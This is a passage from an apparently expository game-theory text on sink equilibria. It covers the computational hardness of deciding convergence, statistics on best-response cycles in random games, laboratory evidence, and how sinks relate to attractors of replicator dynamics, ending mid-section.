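If the clause is true, K's second option is worth at most 208, so K keeps a and C keeps c. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some choice of truth values makes every clause true. The proof as written reverses the priorities for b and the bonuses, but the construction works only with the priorities given here.

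### A game that runs a computer program

The PSPACE results use a game in which best responses carry out a computation. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a finite number of states, a tape divided into cells, and a head at one cell. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine the next state, the symbol to write, and whether the head moves. Deciding whether a machine with a limited tape accepts its input is PSPACE-complete.

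Mirrokni and Skopalik first modify the machine so that it halts only if the original would reject its input. If the original would accept, the new machine erases its tape and starts again. It also restarts if it uses too much tape, or if a counter shows that it has taken more steps than it has possible configurations and so must be in a loop. Without these restarts, the machine could enter a loop that never returns to its starting configuration, so the profile corresponding to that configuration would be transient.

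The next step is to turn the modified machine into a weighted congestion game. One player's strategy represents the machine's state, another's represents the head position, and each tape cell has a player who chooses 0, 1 or blank. Suppose the machine is in state A with its head on cell 3, which contains a 0, and the rule is to write 1, move right and enter state B. The state player must then switch from A to B, the position player from 3 to 4, and the player for cell 3 from 0 to 1.

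A transition player makes these switches profitable. Each strategy of the players who represent the configuration uses two resources. Sharing the first with the transition player gives both players a delay of 1, and sharing the second gives both an enormous delay. The strategy "Read A, 3, 0" uses the second resource of every state except A, every position except 3, and every symbol except 0 in that cell, so the transition player can avoid an enormous delay only by reading the configuration correctly. The matching Write strategy uses the first resource of every state except B, so the state player can avoid a delay of 1 by switching to B. The position player and the player for cell 3 have similar reasons to switch.

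Each machine step takes one round of play. The table leaves out the small delays of 1.

| Transition player's strategy | Delay | What the other players do |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | Nothing |
| Read | 80 | A control player records the change to make |
| Write | 60 | The state, position and cell players make the change |
| Verify | 40 | Another control player allows the round to end |
| Done | 20 | The control players for this change reset, and a clock player leaves a resource used by Wait |
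| Wait | 0 | The clock player returns, which raises the delay to 100 |

The transition player gains by going to the next stage, except that enormous delays make this move unprofitable until the others have finished. The clock player normally has a delay of 100 and would have 110 elsewhere. When the transition player chooses Done, the clock player's delay rises to 120, so it switches to the option with a delay of 110. Once the transition player is back at Wait, the clock player can return to a delay of 100, and the next round begins.

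Several players may want to move at the same stage, but the order of their moves does not affect the result, so play follows the machine even when chance picks who moves. If the machine halts, the transition player can choose a Halt strategy, after which nobody wants to move again, so the starting profile is transient. If the machine runs forever, play keeps returning to the starting profile, which is therefore in a sink.

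The game is small compared with the number of configurations it can represent. A machine with 10 states, 100 cells and three symbols has about 5 × 10⁵⁰ configurations, but the game that represents it needs only about 18,000 players, most of them control players.

In the same game, the counter ensures that play from any configuration eventually halts or restarts, so every sink with more than one profile contains the starting profile. Deciding whether such a sink exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether the starting profile is in one.

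Mirrokni and Skopalik adapt this construction to the other classes in the table, but anonymous games need a different one because a player's payoff cannot depend on who chose what. There, the number of players who choose a certain strategy represents the machine's state.

### Why estimating the probability is also hard

Mirrokni and Skopalik point out that estimating the long-run share of time play spends at its starting profile is at least as hard as deciding whether that profile is in a sink, even if the estimate only has to be correct to within a fixed factor, such as two. The true share is positive if the profile is in a sink and zero otherwise. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the true share is zero, so a fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to decide whether the profile is in a sink.

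Absorption probabilities are still hard to compute if we allow a fixed margin of error. Suppose the machine erases its tape before halting, so that we know which profile play would stop at. From the starting profile, the probability of ending there is 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it runs forever, so we could tell which from an estimate with an error of up to 0.4. Simulating play does not solve the problem, because the machine may run for an exponential number of steps before it halts. The linear equations for absorption probabilities given earlier don't help either, because there is one for each transient profile.

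### Paths that are too long to follow

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when every sink is a pure equilibrium. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for congestion games. In their simplest construction, each player chooses one of two sides, and certain groups of three players incur a penalty if all three choose the same side. A player's cost is the sum of the penalties incurred by the groups they belong to.

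When a player switches to reduce their penalties, the total of all penalties, with each group counted once, falls by the same amount, so the negative of the total is a potential. If the penalties are whole numbers, a switch may lower the total by only 1. A twenty-digit penalty can be close to 10²⁰, so even a game with a short description may allow an enormous number of switches.

Fabrikant and colleagues show that some congestion games have profiles from which even the shortest improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long, so no order of moves leads to one quickly. They also prove that finding an equilibrium that play can reach from a given profile is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. Some special cases are easy, such as when all drivers have the same weight, start and destination. A fast algorithm then finds an equilibrium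 by minimising the potential.

Goemans and colleagues similarly prove that finding a sink is PLS-complete in some valid-utility games, and that some profiles are exponentially far from every sink. The PLS result is consistent with the PSPACE result in the table. Solutions to PLS problems are quick to recognise, as pure equilibria usually are, but recognising a profile in a larger sink can be much harder.

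### Delayed information

Convergence becomes harder to check if players do not see each other's moves immediately. In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues (2013) study whether best responses reach an equilibrium from every starting profile and under every timing of moves. If a fixed number of players take turns, a fast algorithm can check this by examining every profile. If any group of players can move at once and the number of players can grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

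If messages about moves can also arrive late, no algorithm can answer the question for every game, even if games are limited to eleven players. The queue of undelivered messages has no maximum length, so a computation can use it as unlimited memory. The number of possible situations is also infinite, so the earlier proof that a sink exists no longer applies. For two players, Engelberg and colleagues still find a fast algorithm.

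### What this means for sinks as predictions

Some economists argue that a prediction is implausible if it requires somebody to solve an intractable problem. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) traces this idea to Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel. The objection is weaker for sinks than for most solution concepts, because each player only has to find a better or best response, not the sink itself, and finding a response is easy in most of these games.

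Long paths are a more serious problem. If play starts exponentially many moves from every sink, the players will reach only transient profiles in any realistic period, and knowing the sinks is of little help in predicting what they will do. In some of the routing games discussed earlier, the total cost still becomes reasonably low after relatively few moves.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs rely on games with carefully chosen payoffs, so they do not show that ordinary games are hard. In large random two-player games, as we saw earlier, play usually reaches a sink quickly. But unless the standard beliefs about these problems are wrong, no fast method works for every game with a short description.

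### Comparison with mixed equilibria

When every payoff is listed, sinks are much easier to find than mixed Nash equilibria. Finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist because a path from a known starting point in an exponentially large graph must end somewhere. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts that finding a mixed equilibrium stays PPAD-complete when players are allowed to gain up to a small amount ε by switching, provided that ε shrinks polynomially as the game grows.

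For a fixed ε, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta is faster but still not polynomial. With N strategies per player, its running time is about N raised to a power proportional to (log N)/ε². In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) shows that this running time is nearly the best possible under two conjectures about PPAD, one of them a version of the exponential time hypothesis.

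The original hypothesis, about 3-SAT, is false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. But the new 3-SAT algorithm reduces the exponent only by a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of variables. The PPAD version stated in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) ignores logarithmic factors, so this algorithm does not refute it. The algorithm also does not run in polynomial time, so the NP-hardness results above still matter.

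In games with short descriptions, sinks can be harder to identify than approximate equilibria. Mirrokni and Skopalik note that a fast algorithm can find approximate equilibria in anonymous games, while deciding whether a profile is in a sink is PSPACE-complete.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, examine an argument sometimes made in defence of Nash equilibrium, that players will eventually reach one even if a computer cannot find it quickly. A process that moves straight towards a fixed equilibrium always converges, but computing even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that if some process has steps that are always easy to compute and reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even after exponentially many steps, then every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. For sinks, such a process exists when payoffs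 are easy to compute. Under random better responses, each move requires only comparing one player's payoffs, and play reaches a sink with probability 1.

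## How often play fails to settle

The games discussed so far show that best responses can cycle forever. To measure how common this is, researchers draw games at random and work out how often play ends in a cycle. In the standard model, every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and the choice of distribution makes no difference because only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

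### Counting cycles in two-player games

Suppose two players have m strategies each. Column's best response to a given row is equally likely to be any of the m columns, and Row's best response to a given column is equally likely to be any of the m rows. These best responses are independent because each depends on different payoffs.

As shown earlier, every sink of such a game is a pure equilibrium or a simple cycle that uses k strategies of each player. Karelas and colleagues calculate the expected number of cycles for each k, with a pure equilibrium counting as k = 1:

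1. A possible cycle runs from a row r₁ to a column c₁, then to r₂ and c₂, and so on up to cₖ and back to r₁. There are m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1) ways to choose the k rows in order, and the same number of ways to choose the columns.
2. Multiplying these two numbers counts every cycle k times, since any of its k rows could come first. The number of different cycles is therefore [m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)]²/k.
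3. A particular cycle occurs only if 2k best responses all point the right way. Each does so with probability 1/m, so together they do so with probability 1/m²ᵏ.

The expected number of cycles through k rows and k columns is therefore

[m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)]² / (k·m²ᵏ).

For k = 1 the formula gives m²/m² = 1, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average for any m. For m = 2 and k = 2 it gives 4/32 = 1/8, which we can check by listing the cases. Each player has two possible responses to each of the other's two strategies, which gives 16 equally likely combinations, and two of them are Matching Pennies, one for each direction of the cycle. For m = 3, the formula gives 2/9 for k = 2 and 4/243 for k = 3, where the k = 3 cycle is the pattern of Shapley's game.

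The expected number is close to 1/k as long as k is much smaller than √m. Longer cycles are rare. When each player has 100 strategies, the expected total number of cycles that use 20 or more strategies of each player is about 0.002.

### How often two players settle

An average of one pure equilibrium per game leaves room for many games with none. To find their share, start from 1, subtract the expected number of equilibria, add the expected number of pairs of equilibria, subtract the expected number of triples, and so on. Two equilibria cannot share a row or a column, so the expected number of sets of j equilibria is [m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)]²/(j!·m²ʲ). For m = 3, the chance of having no equilibrium is 1 − 1 + 2/9 − 2/243 = 52/243, or about 21%. As m grows, the sum approaches

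1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − … = 1/e ≈ 0.37.

Heinrich and colleagues cite a theorem by Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini that gives the same limit for more than two players. About 37% of random games have no pure equilibrium when there are many players or when at least two players have many strategies.

A game that has a pure equilibrium may also have a cycle. Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, give the probability that a two-player game has exactly j pure equilibria and no longer cycle:

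(2m − j)·[m(m − 1)…(m − j + 1)]² / (m²ʲ⁺²·(j − 1)!).

Summing this over j gives the share of games in which play settles from every starting profile. The last column of the table uses Heinrich and colleagues' exact formula for play that starts at a random profile.

| Strategies per player | Games with no pure equilibrium | Games in which play always settles | Chance that play settles from a random start |
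|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 76% | 77% |
| 10 | 33% | 39% | 48% |
| 100 | 36% | 5% | 17% |

When each player has 100 strategies, nearly two thirds of games have a pure equilibrium, but play reaches one only about a sixth of the time. Suppose Row has just switched to a new strategy in response to Column's current one. Column's best response is equally likely to be any of m strategies. With probability 1/m it is Column's current strategy, and play has reached an equilibrium. Each strategy that Column played earlier also has probability 1/m, and returning to one of them starts a cycle, with k = 2 if it is the one Column played just before. So the more strategies the players have already used, the more likely they are to enter a long cycle instead of stopping at an equilibrium.

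Cycles through k strategies are 1/k as common as equilibria, but on average each attracts k times as much play as an equilibrium does. Play therefore has almost the same chance of ending at an equilibrium as in a cycle with k = 2, k = 3 or any other small k. Heinrich and colleagues show that for large m each of these chances is about √(π/m).

These figures apply only to best responses. Amiet and colleagues proved that in large two-player games that have an equilibrium, players who accept any improvement almost always reach one.

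### More players, fixed order

With three or more players, the order of moves matters a great deal. For a fixed order, Heinrich and colleagues express the chance of settling in terms of a number q, obtained by multiplying together all the players' numbers of strategies and leaving out the largest. This is the smallest number of situations, meaning combinations of the others' strategies, that any player can face. With n players, the chance that play reaches a pure equilibrium lies between

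1/(4√(nq)) and 6n√(log q)/√q.

Both bounds shrink to zero as the number of players grows, or as the number of strategies grows for at least two players. In small games the bounds are far apart. For ten players with two strategies each, q is 512, the lower bound is 0.35%, and the upper bound is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. Heinrich and colleagues got more precise estimates from simulations, drawing ten batches of 1,000 games for each size. They found that games with the same q settled about equally often, including two-player games, where q equals m. By that rule, the ten players would settle in about 8% of games.

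When the next player to move was random, play settled in close to 63% of games with more than two players, even when the games were quite small. That is nearly every game with a pure equilibrium. Play can also follow a repeating sequence in which some players move several times per round. In three-player games, longer sequences of this kind led to an equilibrium more often but took more steps.

Wiese and Heinrich use a stricter condition, that play in a fixed order leads to an equilibrium from every starting point. For three players with two strategies each, they find that 2,870 of the 4,096 possible combinations of best responses, or 70%, meet this condition. Since 77% of the combinations have a pure equilibrium, play in a fixed order can fail to reach an equilibrium that exists in about 6% of these games.

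### More players, random order

Cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many players. Suppose ten players have two strategies each. Once the strategies of players 3 to 10 are fixed, players 1 and 2 face a two-by-two game, which is Matching Pennies with probability 1/8, as in the two-player calculation. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fix the others' strategies, and each gives an independent two-by-two game, so the chance that none contains a cycle is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, use an argument of this kind to prove that games without best-response cycles are extremely rare.

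Yet such a cycle hardly ever traps play. It is a sink only if none of the other eight players wants to move at any of its four profiles. Each of them is content at each profile with probability 1/2, so this happens with probability (1/2)³², or about one in four billion.

Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and play can reach every pure equilibrium from every profile that is not an equilibrium. Almost all random games with a pure equilibrium are connected when there are many more players than strategies per player. The share that are not is at most e^(−cn), where n is the number of players and c is a positive constant. Most profiles in such a game have many arrows leading in and many leading out, and the proof shows that play can get from any of these typical profiles to any other. Play can almost certainly reach a typical profile from any profile with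 at least one arrow out, and an equilibrium has so many arrows leading in that play can almost certainly reach it from a typical profile.

The same work also applies to the 37% of games with no pure equilibrium. If each player has two strategies, play in these games can almost certainly get from any profile to every profile that has at least one arrow leading into it, so all these profiles form a single sink. Each of the 2ⁿ profiles has no arrow leading in with probability 1/2ⁿ, so on average the sink leaves out only about one profile. In random games of this kind, a sink is therefore either a single profile, which predicts play precisely, or nearly the entire game, which rules out almost no profiles.

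Johnston and colleagues' 2026 paper on many-action games covers the case where the number of players stays fixed and the number of strategies grows instead. They prove that, among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected tends to 100% for two players, about 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four.

Tracing play backwards from an equilibrium explains this jump. A line here is a set of profiles that differ only in one player's strategy. With n players, play can arrive at the equilibrium along n lines, each containing m − 1 other profiles. For each of the other n − 1 players, each of these profiles is a best response with probability 1/m, and when it is, play can reach it along that player's line. Each line therefore leads back to about n − 1 further lines. With three players, the number of lines roughly doubles at each step, so the backward search usually reaches much of the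 game and dies out early for only about 0.8% of equilibria. With two players, each line leads back to only about one more on average, so the search is certain to die out, and most profiles have no path to the equilibrium.

### Shared and opposed interests

Karelas and colleagues also study games in which the players' interests are related, so their payoffs are not independent. In a random zero-sum game where each player has m strategies, the probability of a pure equilibrium is (m!)²/(2m − 1)!, which is about one in 9,200 when m is ten. The expected number of longer cycles is still close to 1/k, so play almost always ends in a cycle. If both players always receive the same payoff, play never ends in a cycle.

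Symmetric games, in which both players face the same payoffs with the roles reversed, have on average nearly twice as many pure equilibria as games with independent payoffs. A profile on the diagonal of the table, where both players choose the same strategy, is an equilibrium with probability 1/m instead of 1/m², because one condition covers both players. The m diagonal profiles therefore contribute one equilibrium on average, and the others contribute 1 − 1/m.

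Between these cases, the outcome depends on how the two players' payoffs are correlated. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, by Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and J. Doyne Farmer, draws the payoffs from a normal distribution with a chosen correlation. When the correlation is −0.7 and each player has ten strategies, 2.7% of games have no best-response cycle, compared with 39% when payoffs are independent.

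Giving the two players identical payoffs at some randomly chosen profiles nearly eliminates cycling in large games. Karelas and colleagues report a 2024 result by Hlafo Alfie Mimun, Matteo Quattropani and Marco Scarsini, who let the two payoffs at each profile be identical with probability p and independent otherwise. For any p above zero, the probability that best responses reach a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as m, the number of strategies each player has, grows. A rough calculation shows why. Row's best response leads to the highest of m payoffs. If Column receives the same payoff there, it is also the highest of Column's m options about half the time, and play stops. Each move therefore has a chance of about p/2 of ending at an equilibrium, whatever the value of m, while the chance of closing a loop at any early move shrinks as m grows.

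The game may have to be very large before this happens. If p is 1%, play needs about 200 moves to find an equilibrium in this way. With independent payoffs, play closes a loop after about √(πm) moves, where m is the number of strategies each player has. That is fewer than 200 moves unless m is more than ten thousand.

### Do other learning rules fail in the same games?

Few people follow best responses as mechanically as these models assume, so it matters whether best-response cycles also indicate trouble for more realistic players. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer tested this with six simulated learning rules:

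- reinforcement learning, in which players repeat what has paid well;
- fictitious play;
- replicator dynamics;
- experience-weighted attraction, which combines several simpler rules and fits data from human experiments well;
- a noisy version of that rule, in which players update after every single move;
- a forward-looking version, in which each player predicts the other's next update and responds to it.

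The simulations used 1,000 randomly drawn games with 20 strategies per player and ran each rule from 100 random starting points. A run counted as a failure if the players' mixed strategies had not stabilised by the end. The score used to predict failures is the number of each player's strategies that lie on cycles, divided by the number that lie on cycles or in pure equilibria. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one four-profile cycle scores 2/3. The score ignores the sizes of the basins of attraction, but it is accurate on average. With 30 strategies per player, its mean is 0.70, and the exact formula by Heinrich and colleagues also gives a 70% chance that best responses fail to settle.

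The score explained more than 75% of the variation in failure rates for every rule. But this figure overstates how well cycles predict what happens in a single game, because it is based on failure rates averaged over all games with the same number and lengths of cycles. Some rules also failed in games without cycles, and others settled in games without a pure equilibrium. Fictitious play settled more often than the score predicted because it can approach a mixed equilibrium.

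A second test replaced every best-response payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, which leaves the best-response cycles unchanged. The fit became almost perfect for all rules except fictitious play, so much of the error in the original games came from the payoffs to strategies that were not best responses. If a player's best response has a payoff of 16 and another strategy has a payoff of 15, a player who learns gradually may switch to the other strategy, leave the cycle and reach an equilibrium.

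When players failed to settle, their play was typically chaotic and did not simply follow the best-response cycle. The cycles in these simulations are therefore better seen as a sign that learning may fail than as a description of how players behave when it does.

### What random payoffs leave out

People don't choose the rules of markets and auctions at random. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer compare their approach with work by the ecologist Robert May, who showed that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so May's result raised the question of how they differ from random ones. Pangallo and his coauthors say it is not clear in advance whether real games are stable.

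Some real games clearly differ from random ones. The paper lists road traffic among its complicated and competitive games, yet simple models of traffic are congestion games, which have a potential, so best-response play never cycles. Biggar and Shames note that potential games capture many economic examples. Independently drawn payoffs would almost never produce a potential game with many players, as the ten-player calculation above shows.

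Random payoffs also don't reflect similarities between strategies. A shop that charges £9.99 instead of £10 will usually earn about the same, but in a random game the payoffs from these two prices would be unrelated.

Johnston and colleagues point out that the theorem on connected games applies to any class that makes up a fixed positive share of all games with a pure equilibrium. For example, almost all games with exactly three pure equilibria are connected. But the theorem does not cover classes whose share shrinks to zero, and most games that economists study belong to such classes. It also does not establish how long play takes to reach an equilibrium, which could be far longer than any real interaction lasts.

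Evidence from auctions is more encouraging than the two-player results. Johnston and colleagues mention work by Martin Bichler and others, whose learning rule found equilibria in a wide variety of auctions, although no theorem guarantees this. The rule uses the whole history of play, so its success does not show that best-response play would also settle.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people cycle in games where best responses cycle. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments by Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins mentioned earlier, each person played against the whole group, so payoffs depended on the group's current mix of strategies. A coloured map on the screen showed which choices would pay most at that moment.

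The treatments differed in how quickly people could change their strategies. When people adjusted gradually, play cycled clearly in the direction that standard learning models predict. When they could switch instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control treatments, where everyone chose at the same time in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent.

This pattern fits the conditions under which best-response cycles make sense. People cycled most clearly when they could see the current state of play and respond before others could change it much. When they had to choose simultaneously, they could respond only to past rounds.

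The cycles in the experiment only loosely resemble a best-response sink. In a sink such as the six-profile cycle in Shapley's game, two players visit pure profiles in a fixed order, whereas the experiment tracked the changing proportions of three strategies among eight people. Average play was close to the mixed equilibrium, so someone who looked only at averages could have missed the cycles. And because each strategy in these games was the best response to another, there was no pure equilibrium where play could settle. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would stay in a cycle when, as in many random two-player games, a pure equilibrium exists but best responses do not lead to it.

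## What sinks predict about learning with mixed strategies

In the processes described so far, each player switches from one pure strategy to another. In many other models of learning, players mix strategies and gradually raise the probability of those with high payoffs. Although a sink is a set of pure profiles, sinks are closely connected to where these players end up, but the connection is exact only for some sinks. The relevant sinks are those of the better-response graph, because gradual learners drift towards any strategy that beats their current payoff, not only towards the best one.

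### Gradual learning

The standard model is the replicator dynamic. Let xᵢₐ be the probability that player i plays strategy a, and let x be the whole mixed profile. The probabilities change continuously according to

dxᵢₐ/dt = xᵢₐ [uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

The bracket is the expected payoff of a minus the player's current expected payoff, so the probabilities of strategies that do better than the player's average grow and the probabilities of those that do worse shrink. Biologists use the same equation for the shares of different types in a population.

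A strategy with probability zero stays at zero. Suppose only one player mixes, between strategies a and b, and b pays w more than a. The probability y of b then follows dy/dt = wy(1 − y), so it rises towards 1. With w = 1, it takes about 9.2 units of time to go from 1% to 99%. Play therefore follows an arrow of the better-response graph from one end to the other.

The replicator dynamic belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. In this family, each player totals what every strategy would have earned so far, then chooses the mixed strategy with the highest expected total minus a penalty for concentrating on few strategies. The replicator dynamic uses a penalty based on entropy. Abbadi and colleagues call this family the gold standard for learning in games because it guarantees a limit on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always using the best single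 strategy. With the entropy penalty, a player with m strategies who starts without a bias always has regret below ln m, which is about 1.1 units of payoff for three strategies.

A set of mixed profiles is attracting if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. This must hold for every starting point near the set, including those at which some strategies have probability zero. An attractor is an attracting set that contains no smaller attracting set.

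The content of a set of pure profiles, which Abbadi and colleagues call its span, consists of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to profiles in the set. The content of a pure equilibrium is the equilibrium itself. In Matching Pennies, the sink contains all four profiles, so its content is the whole space of mixed profiles. In Shapley's game, the content of the six-profile sink is six line segments. On each segment, one player mixes two strategies and the other plays a pure one. If both players mixed, some tie would have positive probability, and ties are outside the sink.

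The only attractor of Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamic is the content of its sink. If each player starts with positive probability on both heads and tails, but away from the equilibrium, their probabilities circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it.

### Fictitious play in Shapley's game

According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, many people saw learning as the natural justification for Nash equilibrium until Shapley gave a counterexample in 1964. In his game, players who respond to the frequencies of each other's past choices cycle through the six profiles of the sink, staying at each for longer and longer.

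We can work out how much longer for the rock-paper-scissors version. Row leaves rock for scissors once scissors would have earned as much as rock over the whole history. Rock gains 2 on scissors for each unit of time that Column shows scissors, and loses 1 for each unit that Column shows rock or paper. These gains and losses must cancel between one switch from rock to scissors and the next. During the six spells in between, Column shows paper, rock, rock, scissors, scissors and paper. If each spell is θ times as long as the one before, then

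2(θ³ + θ⁴) = 1 + θ + θ² + θ⁵.

The only solution above 1 is about 2.55, so each lap of six spells eventually takes about 270 times as long as the previous one. Whenever a spell ends, it makes up 61% of the history. The past frequencies therefore keep oscillating and never settle at the equilibrium values of 1/3.

In Matching Pennies, the spells do not grow geometrically, and the past frequencies converge to 1/2 even though the players never stop switching between heads and tails. Ulrich Berger proved that the frequencies in fictitious play converge to Nash equilibrium in every two-player game where one player has only two strategies. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström showed that the frequencies do not converge if play follows a cycle of more than four profiles in a two-player game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy.

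### Can a better learning rule reach equilibrium?

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that some games have no learning rule that converges to the Nash equilibria in a strong sense. They consider every rule that moves continuously through the mixed profiles and stays put at each equilibrium. To count as convergent, it must have a continuous function V that falls along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. Their proof uses this game:

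| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| M | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria: (T, L), (T, R), (M, R), (M, C), (B, C) and (B, L). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one player's strategy. That player is indifferent between the two strategies, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. Together, these equilibria form a closed loop.

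If V existed, the rule would carry the whole space of mixed profiles into an arbitrarily thin band around this loop while keeping the loop fixed. Because the band has a hole and the space does not, this movement would have to tear the space, just as pressing a disc onto its rim while keeping the rim fixed would tear the disc.

Players can still reach an equilibrium in this game despite the theorem. The straight-line rule that Biggar and colleagues discuss moves play toward one chosen equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point. The rule fails the condition on V because it can carry play from near one equilibrium on the loop to another, and V cannot fall between two points where it must have the same value. The loop depends on exact ties. In games without such ties, the straight-line rule meets every condition, although it remains hard to compute.

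Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria in a range of games close to this one, assuming players also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random rules. Even players who jump to random mixed profiles will eventually get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though this may take exponentially long.

### Sinks as substitutes for attractors

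Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, proposed defining the solution of a game by the learning process. Their solution is the chain recurrent set, which consists of the points to which play can return with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. A theorem by Charles Conley guarantees that every such process converges to this set.

In 2019, the same two authors suggested that sinks could serve as simple approximations of the attractors (recounted in Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025, *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*). The outcomes of learning would then be easy to compute from a payoff table, even though the replicator dynamic can follow chaotic paths.

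Biggar and Shames proved part of this idea in 2023 by showing that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains a sink. An attractor must contain a pure profile because the dynamic preserves volume when we measure positions by the strategies' accumulated payoffs. A set of starting points can change shape but keeps its volume, so it cannot converge to a set in the interior of the space. The same argument applies to every subgame on the boundary, until only pure profiles are left. From a pure profile, the dynamic follows the arrows of the better-response graph. The attractor must therefore also contain every profile that better responses can reach, and these profiles include a sink.

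Different attractors do not overlap, so a game has at most as many attractors as sinks. Before this proof, nobody knew whether the number of attractors was always finite. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink and that every sink lies in some attractor. A stronger version of the conjecture was that the attractors are exactly the contents of the sinks.

### How learners leave a sink

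Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted both versions of the conjecture in the same paper, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026. The refutation depends on what happens when several players learn at once. The probability of a pure profile s is the product of the probabilities of the players' strategies, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates:

Σᵢ [uᵢ(sᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x)].

This is the total of what the players would gain if each switched alone to their part in s. It can be positive even if no better response leads to s. The following game has this property:

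| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| M | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| B | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The game's only sink contains every profile except (M, L) and (B, L). Better responses cycle from (T, C) through (T, L), (T, R), (B, R) and (B, C) back to (T, C). Another path goes from (T, C) through (M, C) and (M, R) and rejoins the cycle at (B, R).

At (T, C), Row can gain 1 by switching to M, and Column can gain 1 by switching to L. If they move one at a time, Row's switch to M removes Column's reason to switch to L, and vice versa, so play never reaches (M, L). If they learn gradually, both begin to switch, and the probability of (M, L) grows at a rate close to 1 + 1 = 2.

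Suppose Row plays M with probability z and T otherwise, while Column plays L with probability z and C otherwise. The replicator equation then becomes

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 2z),

so z rises from any small positive value towards 1/2. If z starts at 1%, the probability of (M, L) is one in ten thousand at first and approaches 1/4. Play that starts as close as we like to the sink's content therefore ends up far away from it, so the content is not an attractor.

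Biggar and Papadimitriou call a profile such as (T, C) a local source. It belongs to the sink's content, but in some subgame that extends beyond the content, every player would gain by switching to any strategy they are not using. A local source can also be mixed. They prove that the content of a sink with a local source is never an attractor.

This refutes only the stronger conjecture, because the attractor might be somewhat larger than the content and still contain exactly one sink. To refute the weaker version, they use a subgame with three players in which everyone gets 1 if an odd number of them show heads and 0 otherwise. Starting from three tails, one-at-a-time play stops after one player turns to heads. But suppose that all three show heads with the same probability w. Then

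dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²,

which is never negative. From just above 0, w rises towards 1/2, and from just above 1/2 it rises towards 1. An attractor must contain every point that play can approach from it after arbitrarily small nudges. If it contains three tails, it must therefore also contain three heads.

Biggar and Papadimitriou place this subgame in a larger game with two sinks but only one attractor, where the two profiles belong to different sinks. This construction does not work in two-player games, because there a better-response path always leads from a source to a sink profile. For two-player games they use a longer chain, in which play passes close to a series of mixed rest points on its way from one sink to the other.

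### A test for two players

A sink is most vulnerable in two-by-two subgames where it contains exactly three of the four profiles. In such a subgame, each player can switch alone from the profile diagonally opposite the missing one to their other strategy. Biggar and Papadimitriou call the sink pseudoconvex if, in every such subgame, the two players' gains from these switches add up to zero or less. By the growth formula, the missing profile's probability then does not grow near the opposite profile.

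In the game above, the gap at (M, L) fails the test because the gains at (T, C) add up to 2. Shapley's game passes the test. For example, the tie (Rock, Rock) is diagonally opposite (Scissors, Paper), where Row wins. Row would lose 1 by switching to rock, and Column would gain 1, so the gains add up to zero.

The content of a pseudoconvex sink in a two-player game is always an attractor. To prove this, Biggar and Papadimitriou sum the probabilities of all the profiles in the sink. If the profiles outside have a small total probability ε, the terms that increase the sum are of order ε, while any that decrease it are at most of order ε². The sum therefore rises towards 1 once play is close enough to the content.

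A sink that is a product set has no gaps, so it is pseudoconvex. This includes pure equilibria, and therefore every sink of a potential game. The sinks of two-player zero-sum games are also pseudoconvex, and so are cycles in which every move raises the mover's payoff by the same amount. An algorithm can check pseudoconvexity quickly because it only has to examine two-by-two subgames.

### Any number of players

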